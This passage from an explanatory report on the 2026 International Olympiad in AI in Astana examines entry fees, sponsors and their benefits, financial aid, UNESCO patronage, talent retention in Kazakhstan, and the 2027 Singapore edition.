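### What the fees paid for

The olympiad appears to have no published budget. According to Astana Hub, the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development, the education ministry and the city of Astana supported the event. It is unclear how much of that support was money and how much was venues, staff and transport.

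The public entry fees suggest that somebody was subsidising the teams. The table compares each team fee, divided by the five people it covers, with the fee IOAI charged an observer, an extra adult who comes with a delegation.

| Registration | First team, per person | Second team, per person | Observer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By the end of January | €310 | €600 | €1,600 |
| February to April | €420 | €700 | €1,700 |
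| May | €520 | €740 | €1,800 |

Observers who registered early paid about five times as much as first-team members for much the same room and meals. Fees from observers and second teams may have covered part of the first teams' costs, with sponsors or the host paying the rest.

A rough estimate of the total is possible. If 108 countries sent 128 teams, 20 of those were second teams. At the highest rates, with everyone paying in full, the fees come to

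108 × €2,600 + 20 × €3,700 = €354,800.

At the lowest rates, and with all 40 of the countries that received aid paying nothing for their first team, they come to

68 × €1,550 + 20 × €3,000 = €165,400.

The 128 teams would have had 640 members, including leaders. If a bed and three meals cost €60 a day, an invented but plausible figure, six days for everyone would cost €230,400. On these assumptions, team fees roughly covered board and lodging, and the organisers would have needed other money for the jury's travel, the computing, the ceremonies and the financial aid.

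### The sponsors

The global partners were Google, Huawei, the robot maker Galbot, the university in Abu Dhabi, DeepInfra (which rents out computing for AI models), and the trading firms IMC, Jane Street and HRT. The local partners were Kaspi.kz, Freedom Holding, Documentolog, Higgsfield AI and Astana Hub. IOAI sorts its partners into tiers such as Diamond, Platinum and Gold, but does not publish their prices.

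Kaspi.kz, whose app handles payments and shopping for much of Kazakhstan, was the general partner. It also helps prepare the national team and, with Freedom Holding, funded bonuses for the medallists. Время (2026), in *Все восемь участников сборной Казахстана завоевали медали на IOAI 2026*, gives the amounts as 6.5 million tenge for a gold, 4.3 million for a silver and 2.2 million for a bronze. At the exchange rate in early August, a gold was worth about $14,000. Kazakhstan's eight medals cost the sponsors

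2 × 6.5 + 2 × 4.3 + 4 × 2.2 = 30.4 million tenge,

or about $65,000, plus 2 million tenge for each coach who had trained a medallist.

The article also promotes Kaspi's new AI assistant and ends with the company's hopes for the country. Forbes.kz ran an article with the same headline and subheading half an hour earlier, so the text probably came from the company or the organisers. The article is good evidence of the bonuses and of how Kaspi wants to be seen, but not of how much the sponsorship achieved.

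Anuar Aimoldin, a member of the scientific committee, said in the same article that such events let companies come to the attention of the strongest young people in the world and contribute to the development of AI. IOAI's *Sponsors* similarly offers networking events, a stronger brand and visibility to "the brightest young minds in AI".

In Astana, some of these benefits were concrete:

- The heads of Kaspi and Freedom Holding spoke at the opening ceremony, at which the president also spoke.
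- The schedule gave sponsors two hours with the students after the first contest day, and a share of the next afternoon alongside sport and traditional crafts.
- IOAI published a company profile of Huawei, IOAI (2026), a week before the event. Most of it is about networks, driverless trucks and assisted driving, and competitions for young people come up only at the end.
- The free second entry in the AI Models Track was worth €25,000 to a sponsor.

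Only one organisation can have used the last benefit and entered a second system. IOAI's *What happens when autonomous AI takes on the same tasks* counts 15 systems from 14 organisations, though the track's own pages do not give the number of entrants. IOAI therefore earned at most €25,000 from extra entries.

The trading firms probably wanted access to students most of all. They need people who are good at both mathematics and programming, and an olympiad brings hundreds of them together. Even one successful hire years later could be worth a great deal.

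### Reasons to watch the sponsors' role

Reports from Astana contain little criticism of the companies, but the companies' overlapping roles call for more openness. Huawei staff also helped train the Russian team, and Galbot helped write the 2025 robotics task. Google owns Kaggle, which ran the AI Models Track, and Google could enter that track itself.

None of this shows that a sponsor influenced a result. The scientific committee has the final say on the tasks, and hidden test data make favouritism in scoring difficult. Still, IOAI could reduce doubt by publishing what each sponsor gives and whether its employees write tasks or see them in advance.

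The argument for sponsorship is that it helps fund financial aid for teams. IOAI (2025) credited sponsors with enabling more than 15 teams to travel to Beijing, and in 2026 IOAI approved aid for 40 teams. The aid can include travel as well as the fee, and travel is often the larger expense. For example, a team of five with flights at €800 each would need €4,000 for tickets and at most €2,600 for the fee.

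To receive the aid, a country has to use an online platform called EduSpace in the first round of its national selection. IOAI does not say why it requires this. A common platform might help it check that a country really holds a selection, but countries that can pay for themselves are free to choose another one. Teams that receive aid also have to send IOAI a short report with photographs or testimonials, which it can presumably show to future sponsors.

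### What UNESCO's patronage means

IOAI (2026) announced UNESCO's patronage on 20 April and called it an important milestone. Patronage is UNESCO's highest form of endorsement for an event, according to the UK National Commission for UNESCO's *Receive UNESCO Patronage*. The event must fit UNESCO's work in education, science, culture or communication, and it cannot be commercial.

UNESCO's patronage of the Astana olympiad does not extend to Singapore, because the organisers of a yearly event have to apply again for each edition. UNESCO takes no financial or legal responsibility for the event, and its conditions exclude contributions of money or in kind, so patronage covered none of the costs in Astana. Patronage also does not mean that UNESCO checked the tasks, the scoring or the safety arrangements.

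UNESCO took part in other ways. Its AI ethics team planned a lecture for the students in Astana and was working with IOAI on an ethics module for the first round of national selections in 2026–27. The programme also listed UNESCO as moderator of the session on Kazakhstan's AI strategy. Having a United Nations body in that role was probably more useful to the government than displaying its logo.

### Does an olympiad build national talent?

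Medallists often do well later, but teenagers who can win a medal would probably have had good careers anyway, so their success is not evidence that the olympiad helped them.

The economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule have studied what became of participants in the mathematics olympiad. Those who scored higher as teenagers went on to produce more mathematical research, which suggests that an olympiad is good at identifying talent. But among participants with equal scores, those from poorer countries produced less, which suggests that a country also needs universities and jobs in which people can use their talent.

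These findings apply only partly to the AI olympiad. Mathematicians publish their results, so a researcher can count their papers, but much of the best work in AI is done at companies that publish little of it. The AI olympiad is also too young for a study of careers, since a student who left school after the first edition, in 2024, had finished only two years of university by the third.

Even in twenty years it will be hard to measure what a medal does for a student. A fair test would compare students who just won a medal with students who just missed one, since the two groups should be almost equally good. Suppose that 30% of those who just missed go into AI research and that a medal raises this to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test, a study would need about

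(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 353

students in each group. If 20 students a year fall just above the bronze cut-off and 20 just below it, that takes 18 olympiads.

Kazakhstan's students gain less from hosting the olympiad than from competing in it. DKNews.kz said one benefit was that local students could face the world's best without travelling abroad, but the host's team had only eight students, so the direct benefit was limited to their airfare. The national selection, which took 40 students beyond the online round, matters more, but Kazakhstan would have held one wherever the olympiad took place. Hosting may also have inspired volunteers and schoolchildren who followed the news, though this would be very hard to measure.

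Kazakhstan's bigger problem is keeping and using its talent after the olympiad. Experts told Birbayeva that long-term success depends on keeping talented people, turning research into products and connecting education with innovation. The host and some of its sponsors have different interests in where medallists end up working. Jane Street and HRT are based in New York, and IMC is based in Amsterdam. If one of them hires a medallist from Almaty, the firm benefits from its sponsorship, but Kazakhstan loses a specialist it trained, at least for a time. Kaspi's interests are closer to the country's because it needs engineers in Kazakhstan.

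Kazakhstan can still benefit when medallists leave, because some return with experience or start companies that hire people at home. But whether it gains from its medallists will depend mostly on what it can offer them when they finish university at 22.

### Singapore in July 2027

At the closing ceremony, Kazakhstan's representatives handed the IOAI flag to the delegation from Singapore, which will host the fourth olympiad from 4 to 10 July 2027. IOAI had already given those dates in May, although Safin's *Singapore to Host International AI Olympiad in 2027* and NTU Singapore both treat the handover as the announcement of the next host.

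Nanyang Technological University and AI Singapore, the national AI programme, will host the 2027 olympiad together, with support from the ministries for education and for digital development. Singapore's reasons resemble Kazakhstan's. IOAI's *2027 Singapore* describes the event as a way to draw attention to the country's AI industry and national strategy, and Luke Ong, a vice-president of the university, expects it to strengthen Singapore's standing in AI. He also wants former contestants to help with the technical work.

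The new hosts have far more time, with more than 13 months between the announcement of the dates in May 2026 and the opening. IOAI began preparing with national organisers at a meeting on 15 September, almost ten months before the opening.
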